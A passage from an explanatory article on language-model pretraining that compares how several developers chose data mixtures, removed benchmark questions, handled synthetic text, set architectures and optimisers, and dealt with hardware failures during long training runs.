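| Chinese school mathematics | 12.3% | 1.2–7.4% | 45.9% | 37.9–42.6% |

The same small model scored 20.5% on GSM8K after training for 150 billion tokens on mathematical text the team had selected. Most people would have expected training on research papers to work at least as well.

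Still, the experiment doesn't quite support the rule that people took from it. The models were trained on arXiv text alone, and *DeepSeekMath* says its team had not tested arXiv mixed with other text, or larger models. The small model's science score also started below the 25% expected from random guessing and then fell further, so the model may have been losing the ability to answer in the required form rather than any knowledge of science.

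Marin found something similar when it tested text for its 8-billion-parameter model. It briefly continued training a partly trained model, with 30% of the text from supposedly high-quality sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia. The model got better at predicting text of that kind but worse at benchmark tasks. Marin's explanation is that papers and encyclopedia articles contain few questions with answers, whereas the ordinary web has plenty. When it replaced half of that 30% with FLAN, a Google collection of written tasks with answers, most of the models beat the one trained on the ordinary mixture. Using FLAN for the full 30% gave worse results than the ordinary mixture. Marin still used arXiv in its last training phase, as 5.2% of the mixture.

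### Setting the mixture

With the sources ready, the team decides how much of each to use. Microsoft AI settled on this mixture:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
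| Books and journals | 0.6 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

SmolLM3's first stage was very different, with 75% English web text, 12% other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. Hugging Face had begun with 25% code, because earlier research recommended that share and reported that code improves reasoning in general. In its own tests, 25% code clearly lowered scores on English benchmarks, and 10% did no better on them than no code. It still included 10% because it wanted a model that could program. Neither mixture is wrong, because the two companies had different goals, and Microsoft AI was building mainly for programming and reasoning.

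Hugging Face tried two programs that choose the mixture automatically and found that they mostly recommended using more of whatever data it had most of. It went back to testing mixtures by hand, and used the full-size model because a small one might not be able to absorb as many languages. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and used the results to guide its search for a good mixture.

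That approach had misled Microsoft AI once before. For an earlier model, it prepared one mixture heavy in science and another heavy in code. At 5 billion active parameters, the science mixture did better on science text. At 23 billion, it led early in training, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through 20 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI traced this to two science sources that contained many near-duplicates and made up 11.8% of the science mixture but only 0.3% of the code mixture. It suspects that the small model learned a lot from these sources, while the large one soon had nothing new to learn from them.

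A small source has to be repeated if it is to make up a large share of the training text. Microsoft AI allowed at most eight passes over any dataset. Hugging Face had only 54 billion tokens of mathematics for SmolLM3's first stage and stopped at 3% because a larger share would have meant more than five passes. For the later phase of training, Microsoft AI also looked for signs of memorisation by measuring how much of the recent fall in loss on each source came from tokens the model already predicted with over 99% confidence. It allowed fewer further passes over sources where that share was high.

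Order matters too, because the text a model trains on last strongly influences how it behaves. Teams therefore save small, high-quality collections for the end. SmolLM3 trained on 8 trillion tokens of the general mixture, then 2 trillion with better code and mathematics, and finally 1.1 trillion with worked reasoning and question-and-answer text. To choose the later text, the team took a copy of the model at 7 trillion tokens and trained it briefly on a blend of the general mixture and a candidate dataset.

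A published training schedule can look more deliberate than it was. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model went through five training phases, and Marin says it planned none of them in advance. It changed the training text at 3.8 trillion tokens partly because its main dataset was running out. It also chose how many times to repeat its best sources "more or less arbitrarily".

### Removing test questions

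Benchmark questions circulate on the web, often with answers, and a model that has trained on them will score better than it should. The usual remedy is to remove pages that share long runs of words with a benchmark. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes this process for FineMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages. FineMath's makers removed any page that shared 13 consecutive words with any of four well-known benchmarks, and they published the logs. Microsoft AI looks for near-matches in runs of 20 words and also removes pages from websites where developers share datasets. Matching on shorter runs finds more of the questions but also removes more pages that don't contain any. Neither short nor long runs reliably catch reworded or translated questions.

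Microsoft AI admits that its methods for keeping benchmark questions out of the training text are imperfect. Text that should only have improved coding also raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge, apparently because so many people keep copies of benchmarks on GitHub, so Microsoft AI relies on private tests. Teams that use public datasets inherit any benchmark questions in them. Marin warns about its own scores because several large public collections, including the ones it trained on, contain benchmark questions.

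### The dispute over machine-written text

Developers disagree most sharply about whether to train a model on text that another model wrote. One reason to do so is that good human text is scarce. *RePro* (2025) points out that the supply is becoming a bottleneck and that quality filters discard much of what a crawl collects. A language model can rewrite some of the discarded pages in clear prose or as questions and answers.

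Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which they trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from scratch were clearly worse on their own, but they also helped after about 20 billion tokens when they made up one third of the mixture. The rewriting model had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones didn't necessarily produce better text.

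The speed-up is probably smaller in practice, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered. Asking a model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia has some of the same effect as a quality filter, which every serious developer already has. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated rewritten text less well. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a better way of rewriting gave gains of 2 to 3 percentage points for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the comparison was with another machine-written collection. It also warns that careless generation can do harm.

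Some developers came to regret leaving out machine-written text. Marin excluded several artificial mathematics datasets from an early cooldown because they looked repetitive, and now calls that a mistake. Adding them later raised its GSM8K score from 51% to 61%, though some of the gain may just reflect practice for the test, since the collection they came from includes GSM8K problems and imitations of them. Hugging Face added machine-rewritten text in SmolLM3's second stage.

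Microsoft AI leaves such text out of pretraining. It wants its models to learn from human knowledge rather than imitate existing models, and it argues that abilities learned by imitation come faster but are less robust and harder to steer in the long reinforcement learning that follows. It also tries to remove machine-written pages from its crawl by running a detector and inspecting suspicious websites by hand. However, language models still choose much of the human-written text that it keeps. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models grades the web pages about code.

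MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a model trained without machine-written text can be competitive with others of its size. Testing whether leaving out that text improved the model would require training a second model with it.

Training each generation of models on the output of the last may also lead to collapse, in which rare knowledge disappears. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration with rewritten text, though mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. They tested only one generation, so their results don't show what happens after several.

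Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in how much human text developers have. Microsoft AI had so much general web text that it used only about half. A team without its own crawl of a trillion pages has more to gain from rewriting. The drawback of Microsoft AI's policy looks greatest in mathematics, where it had to train on its human-written text more than five times.

### Why developers disclose so little about their data

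Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can work out its design from the files, but not what it trained on. Keeping the data secret therefore still protects a developer that has released everything else. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat how they choose text as a trade secret. Microsoft AI gives privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons for not naming all its datasets and suppliers.

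The legal risk is large. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion over roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the maximum penalty was $150,000 a book, which would have come to $75 billion. The settlement concerned how Anthropic got the books, as the court had accepted the training itself as fair use. Anthropic said that its commercial models had not trained on those copies. A developer that published a full list of its sources would give any future claimant much of the evidence.

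Copyright can't explain all of the secrecy, though. Willison reads the ruling as allowing a company in the United States to buy used books, scan them and train on the scans. Yet booksellers kept receiving huge orders from anonymous buyers. In 2026 the news site 404 Media hid a tracking device in one shipment and followed it to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon may have wanted secrecy because of competitors or prices.

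Licences and privacy limit what developers can release or disclose, even when they would like to be open. The right to train on a text doesn't usually include the right to republish it, and Microsoft AI's contracts with data suppliers have confidentiality terms. Web crawls also pick up personal details, so the FineWeb team masked email and IP addresses before releasing its collection.

Two technical reports from 2026 differ in what they disclose about their training text. *EngGPT2* names public datasets, their licences and the years of Common Crawl it used, so a reader can download much the same text. Microsoft AI used no public training datasets. Its report is unusually detailed, giving page counts, filters, repeat limits and the share of each broad category, but it omits the weights of the hundreds of datasets within those categories and the names of the publishers. A reader could build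 a similar pipeline but couldn't obtain the text.

Even partial disclosure lets outsiders check a claim. Microsoft advertised its data as clean and commercially licensed, and Willison at first wondered whether the company had avoided unlicensed web pages. He learned from the technical report that it had crawled the public web like everyone else, and he corrected his post. He could check much less about Inkling, an open-weight model that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released six weeks later. In its data document, the company discloses little about the 45 trillion training tokens except that they came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties.

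## Setting the architecture and the optimiser

The files of an open-weight model show its architecture, but they usually don't list the learning rate, batch size or other optimiser settings. For those, a team depends on what other developers report and usually has to do some tuning of its own.

Marin gave its 8-billion-parameter model the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because copying a well-known model was a safe choice. Its 32-billion-parameter model has the dimensions of OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A published recipe recommended a learning rate of 0.002, but Marin found training unstable at that rate and settled on 0.001 for the smaller model, which is still about three times the rate used for OLMo 2 7B.

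| Setting | Marin 8B | Marin 32B | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 64 | 60 |
| Width | 4,096 | 5,120 | 3,072 |
| Type | Dense | Dense | Mixture of experts |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 32 / 8 | 40 / 8 | 48 / 8 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW | Muon, with AdamW for the embeddings and output layer |
| Peak learning rate | 0.001, later 0.0017 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 (Muon), 0.0002 (AdamW) |
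| Tokens per batch | 4 million, rising to 17 million | About 34 million | 101 million, rising to 134 million |
| Z-loss weight | 10⁻⁴, at the end only | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶, from mid-run |

All three have eight key-value heads, like Llama 3 8B. Teams also tend to copy the weight decay, gradient-clipping threshold and warm-up length. They focus their tuning on the learning rate and its schedule and, in mixture-of-experts models, on balancing the load across experts.

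### Depth, width and attention

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

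Hugging Face cites research in which deep, narrow models beat shallow, wide ones of the same size, though extra depth helps only up to a point. Wide models run faster because chips can do more of the work in parallel. Arcee gave its smallest Trinity model 56 layers of width 1,024 to test how much depth would help, but the next size up has only 32 layers of width 2,048. Since nobody has a formula for the best shape, it is reasonable to copy one that works.

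Attention happens in many heads at once. In each head, every token gets a query, a key and a value, which are lists of typically 128 numbers. To decide how much one token should draw on an earlier one, the head multiplies the query of the first by the key of the second:

score = q·k / √d

Here d is the length of the lists. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

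While a model generates text, it must store the keys and values of every earlier token. This takes 2 × key-value heads × layers × head dimension numbers per token. With the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B and two bytes per number, the keys and values for 65,536 tokens take up 8.6 gigabytes. They would take up 34 gigabytes if each of the 32 query heads had its own set. Llama 3 instead uses grouped-query attention, in which four query heads share each set. Hugging Face tested this on 1-billion-parameter models and found that up to eight query heads could share a set with little loss of quality, while sharing among 16 or all 32 was clearly worse. Another way to save memory is a sliding window, used in three out of four of Trinity's layers, which limits a layer's attention to the last few thousand tokens.

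### Dense or mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts uses only a few of its experts for each token but has to keep them all in memory, so the choice between the two designs depends mostly on where the model will run. Hugging Face chose a dense design for SmolLM3 because it wanted the model to run on phones and laptops. For a model that runs in a data centre, a mixture of experts usually performs better for the same amount of computation. Marin found that a mixture of experts beat a dense model of similar size even though it used the chips less efficiently.

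Mixture-of-experts models have become sparser. Mixtral, from 2023, uses two of its eight experts for each token. Kimi K2 uses nine of 385, and Trinity Large five of 257, counting the one expert in each that handles every token.

The difficulty is in sharing out the tokens. A small router scores the experts for each token and picks the best. An expert that gets more tokens learns more, so the router picks it more often, and others can end up with almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3 handled this by adding a bias to each expert's score. After every step, the training program raises the bias of underused experts by a fixed amount and lowers the bias of overused ones. Arcee suspected that with a fixed step the biases could never settle, because they would keep overshooting. For Trinity Large it made the step depend on the size of the imbalance:

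step = λ·tanh(κ(n̄ − nᵢ)/n̄)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens expert i received, and n̄ is the average per expert. Arcee set λ to 0.0005 and κ to 2. An expert that received half the average then gets about three quarters of the full step, and one that is 1% below the average gets 2% of it. Arcee also smooths the steps over time.

According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the team had only briefly tried this at very small scale before adding it to the real run as one of six emergency measures. Lowering the learning rate and two other targeted fixes had each helped for a while before the experts collapsed again. The other five measures were z-loss, more precise arithmetic, a second penalty for uneven use of experts, six initial dense layers instead of three, and preventing tokens from attending to unrelated documents packed into the same sequence.

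### QK-norm and z-loss

Nothing in the attention formula limits how large a score can get. If training makes the queries and keys steadily larger, softmax ends up giving nearly all the weight to one token. A small change in the parameters can then switch the weight to a different token, and training becomes unstable. QK-norm rescales each query and key before the head multiplies them:

q̂ = γ·q / RMS(q), where RMS(q) = √((q₁² + … + q_d²)/d)

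The key is rescaled in the same way. The model learns the scaling factors γ. If they equal one, each rescaled list has length √d, so the score can't exceed √d, which is 11.3 when d is 128. At that maximum, a head can still give one token about 80,000 times the weight of a token with a score of zero.

Z-loss deals with a similar problem at the output. The network gives every token i in its vocabulary a raw score zᵢ, and the probability of that token is exp(zᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every score changes Z but none of the probabilities, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the scores from drifting upwards together. Eventually they get too large for low-precision arithmetic. Z-loss adds a penalty:

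penalty = λ(ln Z)²

With λ at 10⁻⁴, the z-loss penalty is 0.01 when ln Z is 10 and 1 when ln Z is 100, so it is negligible unless ln Z grows abnormally large. Hugging Face saw no effect from z-loss in its own test, and left it out of SmolLM3 because the company's implementation slowed training.

Marin trained most of its 8-billion-parameter model without z-loss too. When the team lowered the learning rate much further than before on a copy of the model, the training loss began to rise slowly. Neither resetting the optimiser nor removing weight decay helped. The team then tracked the size of each part of the network and found that the output layer was exploding. Adding a z-loss with a weight of 10⁻⁴ fixed the problem.

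Arcee meant to use the same z-loss weight for Trinity Large, but a bug in the training code set it to zero. The team saw the output scores still growing and turned the penalty on mid-run, at a weight of only 10⁻⁶ because larger values destabilised the network. The run therefore seems to have got through its early crisis with only five of the six measures in place, so z-loss probably wasn't responsible for the recovery.

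### How QK-norm spread

Henry and colleagues proposed normalising queries and keys in 2020, for machine translation. In 2023 a Google team used the technique to stabilise an image model with 22 billion parameters, and the next year Meta used it in Chameleon, its model for images and text. By 2025 it was in OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and Marin had switched its 32-billion-parameter model to it partway through training. Techniques like this spread easily because a report can explain them in one line.

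That doesn't prove large models need QK-norm. Marin's developers point out that Meta seems to have trained much bigger Llama 3 models without it, and their own 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion were also stable. Careful tuning may be enough to keep training stable, but it takes time, and a failed run wastes far more compute than a few extra operations per layer use. SmolLM3's developers decided against QK-norm because their model was small enough to be at less risk of instability, and they had read that QK-norm hurts performance on long texts.

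### Adam, clipping, weight decay and batch size

The standard optimiser is AdamW. For every parameter w it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε)

The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The values 0.9 and 0.95 are common choices. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about η per step, whatever the gradient's size.

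Gradient clipping limits the damage from a bad batch. If the overall size of the gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a threshold c, the program scales it down:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

With Adam, gradient clipping limits how much of the next update comes from a single unusual batch, rather than directly capping the update's size, as people often describe it. Suppose one batch produces a gradient 100 times the usual size. Without clipping, Adam's next step is only about half as large as usual, but over 90% of it comes from that batch. Clipping the gradient to five times the usual size reduces the batch's share to just over a third, and clipping it to the usual size reduces the share to a tenth.

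Marin began its 32-billion-parameter run with the customary gradient-clipping threshold of 1.0. Gradients in the run usually had a size of about 0.2, so this threshold let through gradients up to five times larger than normal. Marin lowered the threshold to 0.2 after 56,400 steps, but the loss kept spiking because clipping did not address the underlying cause.

AdamW also applies weight decay by multiplying each parameter by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is now the weight decay. With Marin's learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.05, a parameter that received no other updates would shrink by about 63% in 20,000 steps. Copying the weight decay reproduces this shrinkage only if the learning rate is copied too.

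Batch size depends on the machines as much as on theory. Marin tripled the batch size for its 8-billion-parameter model when training moved to a larger group of chips. Averaging over three times as many tokens cuts the noise in the gradient by a factor of √3, so the team multiplied the learning rate by √3. Marin's larger model had a slightly smaller batch for a while because it was running on three groups of chips and the batch size had to be divisible by three.

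### Carrying a learning rate to a wider model

A team can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but not on the full-size one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out how to carry the best rate over from the small model to the large one, using a method called maximal update parametrisation, or µP.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, where n is the width. Under Adam, every one of those parameters moves by about η per step. The moves respond to the same inputs, so their effects tend to add up instead of cancelling, and the unit's output can change by about n × η. To keep that change the same at every width, the learning rate has to fall as the width rises:

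η(wide) = η(narrow) × n(narrow) / n(wide)

Suppose a model of width 1,280 trains best at a learning rate of 0.004. At a width of 5,120, the rule gives a quarter of that rate, 0.004 × 1,280/5,120 = 0.001. For inputs of size one, a step can then change a unit's output by up to 5.12 in both models. If the team kept 0.004 for the wide model, a step could change the output by about 20, and training might well diverge. The embeddings keep their old rate because looking up a token's row involves no sum over the width. The starting parameters are random, so their contributions to the sum partly cancel, and their typical size only has to halve.

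Yang and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and used the result for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model.

The theory covers only changes in width. In the paper's experiments, the best settings also stayed roughly the same across moderate changes in depth, batch size and length of training, but this is an empirical result and could fail in a much longer run. Weight decay doesn't carry over. Each step shrinks the weights in proportion to ηλ, so if the learning rate η falls by a factor of four, the decay becomes four times weaker unless someone raises λ. The rule also assumes that Adam's ε is too small to matter. Gradients shrink as a network gets wider, and once they are near ε, often 10⁻⁸, the parameters move by less than η.

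Cohere used µP for its Command A model. Marin tried it and decided it was "not worth it compared to our heuristic version".

### Cosine or a plateau

The learning rate also changes during the run. For years most teams used a cosine schedule after the warm-up:

η(t) = ½·η_max·(1 + cos(πt/T))

The learning rate falls slowly at first, reaches half its peak in the middle and approaches zero at step T. The alternative is warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, which holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

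The cosine formula includes the run length, T, so a team has to choose it before training starts. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training* (2024) points out that researchers fitting scaling laws with cosine therefore have to train a new model from scratch for every length they want to measure. If they use a constant learning rate instead, they can train one model and branch off a short cooldown at each length.

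Marin's report *Deciding the optimal lr schedule (which is cosine)* compared the schedules on a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Cosine beat linear decay, and both beat WSD with a flat plateau, which did better the longer its decay was. All the runs with a peak learning rate of 0.008 were significantly better than the one at 0.0008, so a team that compared schedules at a single badly chosen peak could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

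Marin's 8-billion-parameter model shows why a team might accept a slightly worse loss in exchange for a learning-rate plateau. The plateau suited the run because nobody had planned its phases in advance. At first the team lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 to check on progress. Doubling both the dips and the intervals between them improved several test losses, which agrees with the later finding that long decays help.

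The plateau may have had another drawback. This model followed instructions poorly after fine-tuning, although the same fine-tuning recipe worked well on Llama 3 and OLMo. To find out why, the team trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each for Marin's *Experiment 950*. Their final losses were very similar, but the WSD model's parameters were the largest in magnitude. After fine-tuning, it averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, against 0.88 for cosine with the same peak learning rate and 1.10 for cosine with a lower peak.

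All three scores are very low, and each is an average of only four runs. The gap between WSD and cosine at the same peak is less than two standard errors. The comparison with the low-peak model is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the problem comes from keeping the learning rate high for a long time, whatever the schedule. Marin interprets the results the same way. Larger parameters need larger updates to change the model's behaviour, and raising the fine-tuning learning rate had already solved much of the problem.

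Later in the 8-billion-parameter run, Marin stopped using the periodic dips and evaluated a running average of the parameters instead. The averaged model's loss was lower than the live model's by a nearly constant amount. The Kempner Institute's *Anytime Pretraining* tests whether such averaging could replace the decay, on models of up to 300 million parameters. It finds WSD competitive, but notes that WSD still requires choosing when the decay begins.

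Arcee combined the two shapes for Trinity Large, using a cosine curve for the final decay. The decay stopped at a tenth of the peak learning rate so that the model could go straight on to training with longer texts. The learning rates of the two smaller Trinity models had fallen to zero and needed a second warm-up.

### Muon

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats each layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas Adam treats each parameter separately. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ. The entries of Σ give M's strength in each of a set of independent directions, and a few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives all the directions equal strength. A few extra matrix multiplications approximate UVᵀ well enough.

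Jordan developed Muon for a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, and it set records there. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, adapted Muon to large models, where most tricks that win such a contest might be expected to fail. In February 2025 it reported that Muon needed two additions at that scale, weight decay and a rescaling of its updates to match the size of AdamW's. With those, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the compute. Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

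At that scale, attention scores grew faster with Muon than with AdamW. QK-norm didn't suit K2's compressed form of attention, so Moonshot wrote a rule that shrinks a head's query and key parameters whenever the head's largest score passes a threshold. Moonshot reported no loss spikes. Trinity uses ordinary attention, so Arcee could use QK-norm, and it gives Muon as a main reason for doing so.

Arcee didn't adopt Moonshot's rescaling. It went back to a rule of Jordan's:

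adjusted rate = η·√(max(1, outputs/inputs))

Doubling the width doubles both dimensions of the matrix, its outputs and its inputs, so Muon's learning rate stays the same, whereas Adam's would have to halve. Arcee's peak rates for Muon fit this fairly well, at 0.001 for widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and 0.0008 for 3,072. A team that switched from AdamW to Muon but kept µP's rule for Adam would set its rate far too low for wide models.

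Arcee trained Trinity Large with Muon on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, but this doesn't show that Muon was better than AdamW, because nobody trains a model of that size twice to compare. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared carefully tuned optimisers on small models. The best of Muon's family were 1.4 times faster than AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Arcee also chose Muon because it works better with very large batches, and Trinity's batches were among the largest reported.

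### What small choices cost on long texts

Most pretraining uses short sequences, often of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Near the end, when it is too late to change the design, the team trains the model on much longer sequences so that it can handle a book or a large body of code.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), measured how much the design matters. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 140 billion tokens each, followed by 10 billion tokens of long text. All the models used the same training text, tokenizer and learning rate. They differed mainly in whether they used QK-norm (and where they normalised), grouped-query attention or sliding windows, and in whether they were pretrained on sequences of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Each of these choices had already appeared in a Llama, Qwen or OLMo model. The work took over 170,000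 GPU-hours, about one and a half times what the SmolLM3 team used for all its ablations.

On HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Most of the choices did little harm alone. Sliding windows lowered the score by about one point in a model without grouped-query attention, but by nine on average in models that had it. QK-norm was the exception, and removing it from the OLMo 3 design, while also normalising before each part of a layer instead of after, raised the score by six points. The best predictor the team found for a model's score was the number of the four features it had, which explained about two thirds of the variation.

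Ordinary tests were poor predictors of how well these designs handled long texts. The loss at the end of pretraining explained 29% of the variation in long-text scores, and a set of 16 standard benchmarks explained 17%. Hugging Face's finding that grouped-query attention does no harm came from benchmarks of this kind, so it may hold for short texts and still mislead a team that wants a long-text model. Even after training on 50 billion tokens of long text, the worst design scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after one billion.

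Dropping QK-norm isn't always an option. Bertsch and colleagues tried a design that normalised after each part of a layer and had no QK-norm, and it diverged every time. A model can also combine QK-norm, grouped-query attention and sliding windows and still do well on long texts. Trinity Large has all three, and it scored 0.976 out of 1 at finding facts hidden in texts of 512,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest it had trained on. However, that test is easier than HELMET, and Trinity Large is a far larger model with other features, such as a gate on the output of attention, that may offset the harm. Arcee's smallest model, which has the same three features, at first scored only 0.38 on a shorter version of the test. It reached 0.864 after the team trained it on longer sequences and changed the training text and settings.

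A team can find out early whether a design works on long texts. Bertsch and colleagues got meaningful long-text scores from models trained on only 70 billion tokens, so the ablations for any design meant for long texts could include a short trial of context extension.

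## Running the job and repairing it

Once the design is settled, the team starts the main run and watches it for weeks or months. The chips combine their gradients at every step, so none of them can continue without the others. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, notes that the whole job had to be restarted when one of its 480 GPUs failed. To limit the lost work, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's running averages. At each stop, the team loses the time it takes to replace the faulty machine, plus all the training since the last checkpoint.

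Engineers follow the run on a handful of curves. Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, shows whether the machines are working properly. The training loss and the size of the gradient show whether the model is still learning steadily. Every so often the team also measures the loss on held-out text, which the model doesn't train on, and runs some benchmarks. The usual faults look like this:

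| What the curves show | Common cause | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput falls to zero | A machine has crashed or hung | Swap the machine and restart from the last checkpoint |
| Throughput sags but the loss looks normal | Slow storage, a faulty data loader or one slow chip | Try to reproduce the slowdown on fewer machines |
| The loss turns into "not a number" | Faulty memory, or values too large for the number format | Test the machines and go back to a checkpoint |
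| The loss jumps, then returns to its old path | Often unclear, perhaps an unlucky batch | Leave it alone |
| The loss jumps and stays high | Training has become unstable | Go back, skip some batches, lower the learning rate or change the design |
| The training loss shifts but the held-out loss doesn't | The training text has changed | Check the mixture and the shuffling |
| The loss looks normal but benchmark scores lag | A silent bug | Compare with an earlier model and test whatever is new |

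*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a report from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, warns that many web-based plotting tools show only a sample of the recorded points, so a short spike may not appear.

### When machines fail

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Over 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. The individual chips were fairly reliable, with one interruption for every 5.8 years of chip time, but the job stopped often because it needed all of them at once.

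The same division is possible for some other runs:

| Run | GPUs | Length | Recorded trouble | Chip time per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2 months | At least 35 manual and about 70 automatic restarts | 1.6 years |
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 months | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 4–7 years |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 5.8 years |

These counts differ in scope. Meta counted every unexpected interruption to Llama 3, while the figure in *BLOOM* (2022) covers only failed GPUs. A deadlock in the data loader and a shortage of disk space also stopped the BLOOM run for 5 to 10 hours at a time.

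OPT-175B, which Meta built to match GPT-3, still stands out because Meta released the engineers' logbook along with the model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes manual restarts in which the team paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad machines, removed them, and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team removed over 100 machines in two months. If each machine held eight GPUs, the run used 124 at a time, so the team replaced nearly as many machines as it was using.

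Engineers who took turns on call wrote most of the OPT-175B logbook's 114 pages. *opt 175b*, a page of notes on the run, estimates from the total number of operations that the machines were training for only 52% to 59% of the time. For Llama 3, the figure was over 90%. A later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs reached 95% to 97%, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), and ByteDance reports 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. Software now does much of what OPT's engineers did by hand at night. These figures use slightly different definitions, but the differences are too small to explain the improvement since OPT.

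Meta's later run still had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would stop about every 50 minutes. The causes also change. Faulty GPU computation used to be the main cause, until Meta worked on specific faults and removed faulty chips more aggressively. It now accounts for 7.4% of interruptions, and GPU memory is the top cause at 22.9%. Some storage drives failed because of a bug in their firmware. Last year's list of common faults would give a team a reasonable start, but the team would still meet some new ones.

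The standard precaution is to keep spare machines. BLOOM had 32 spare GPUs in addition to the 384 in use, and LLM360 kept four spare machines in addition to 60 in use. Replacing hardware isn't always necessary. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites a ByteDance study of 19 large jobs in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73%. Because these results differ so much, a team probably has to use its own records to decide when to replace a machine and when just to restart.

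Some teams can't keep such records. The Falcon team rented its GPUs in a cloud that assigned a new, anonymous set of machines at every restart, so the team never knew which ones had caused trouble before. It trained its largest model on 4,096 A100s, which together accumulate more than 11 years of use in a day. The team behind Salamandra, a family of models from Barcelona, had other problems. According to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), it started on a brand-new computer, which made faulty GPUs more likely. After the computer opened to other users, every restarted job had to queue for machines.

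### Faults without an error message

A crash is obvious. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) distinguishes crashes from subtler faults that leave the machine running. Corrupted GPU memory can produce wrong results, and a failed power feed can slow a chip down. Because every chip waits for the slowest, one slow chip lowers the throughput of the whole job.

Most of Falcon's hardware failures came from corrupted rows in GPU memory, which didn't always produce an error code. They usually showed up as "not a number", a special value that a computer returns for an undefined calculation. Falcon's engineers therefore ran large matrix multiplications on every machine before each start. During training, they checked the data passing between machines for the same invalid values to locate the fault.

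A chip that returns an ordinary but wrong number is a worse problem. Meta looks for such errors by repeating a fully deterministic training run on a single machine. Each run uses the same text at each step, so a healthy machine should produce equivalent checkpoints every time. If two checkpoints differ, something in the machine is computing incorrectly.

Doing this across a whole cluster takes time, so companies also watch the training curves. Over three months, ByteDance's monitoring system, ByteRobust, recorded 38,236 failures with an explicit error and 5,948 without one, about one in seven of the total. To catch failures without an explicit error, the system looks for a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradient. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that by then the fault has already affected training. A fault that raises the loss by only 2% wouldn't set off this alarm.

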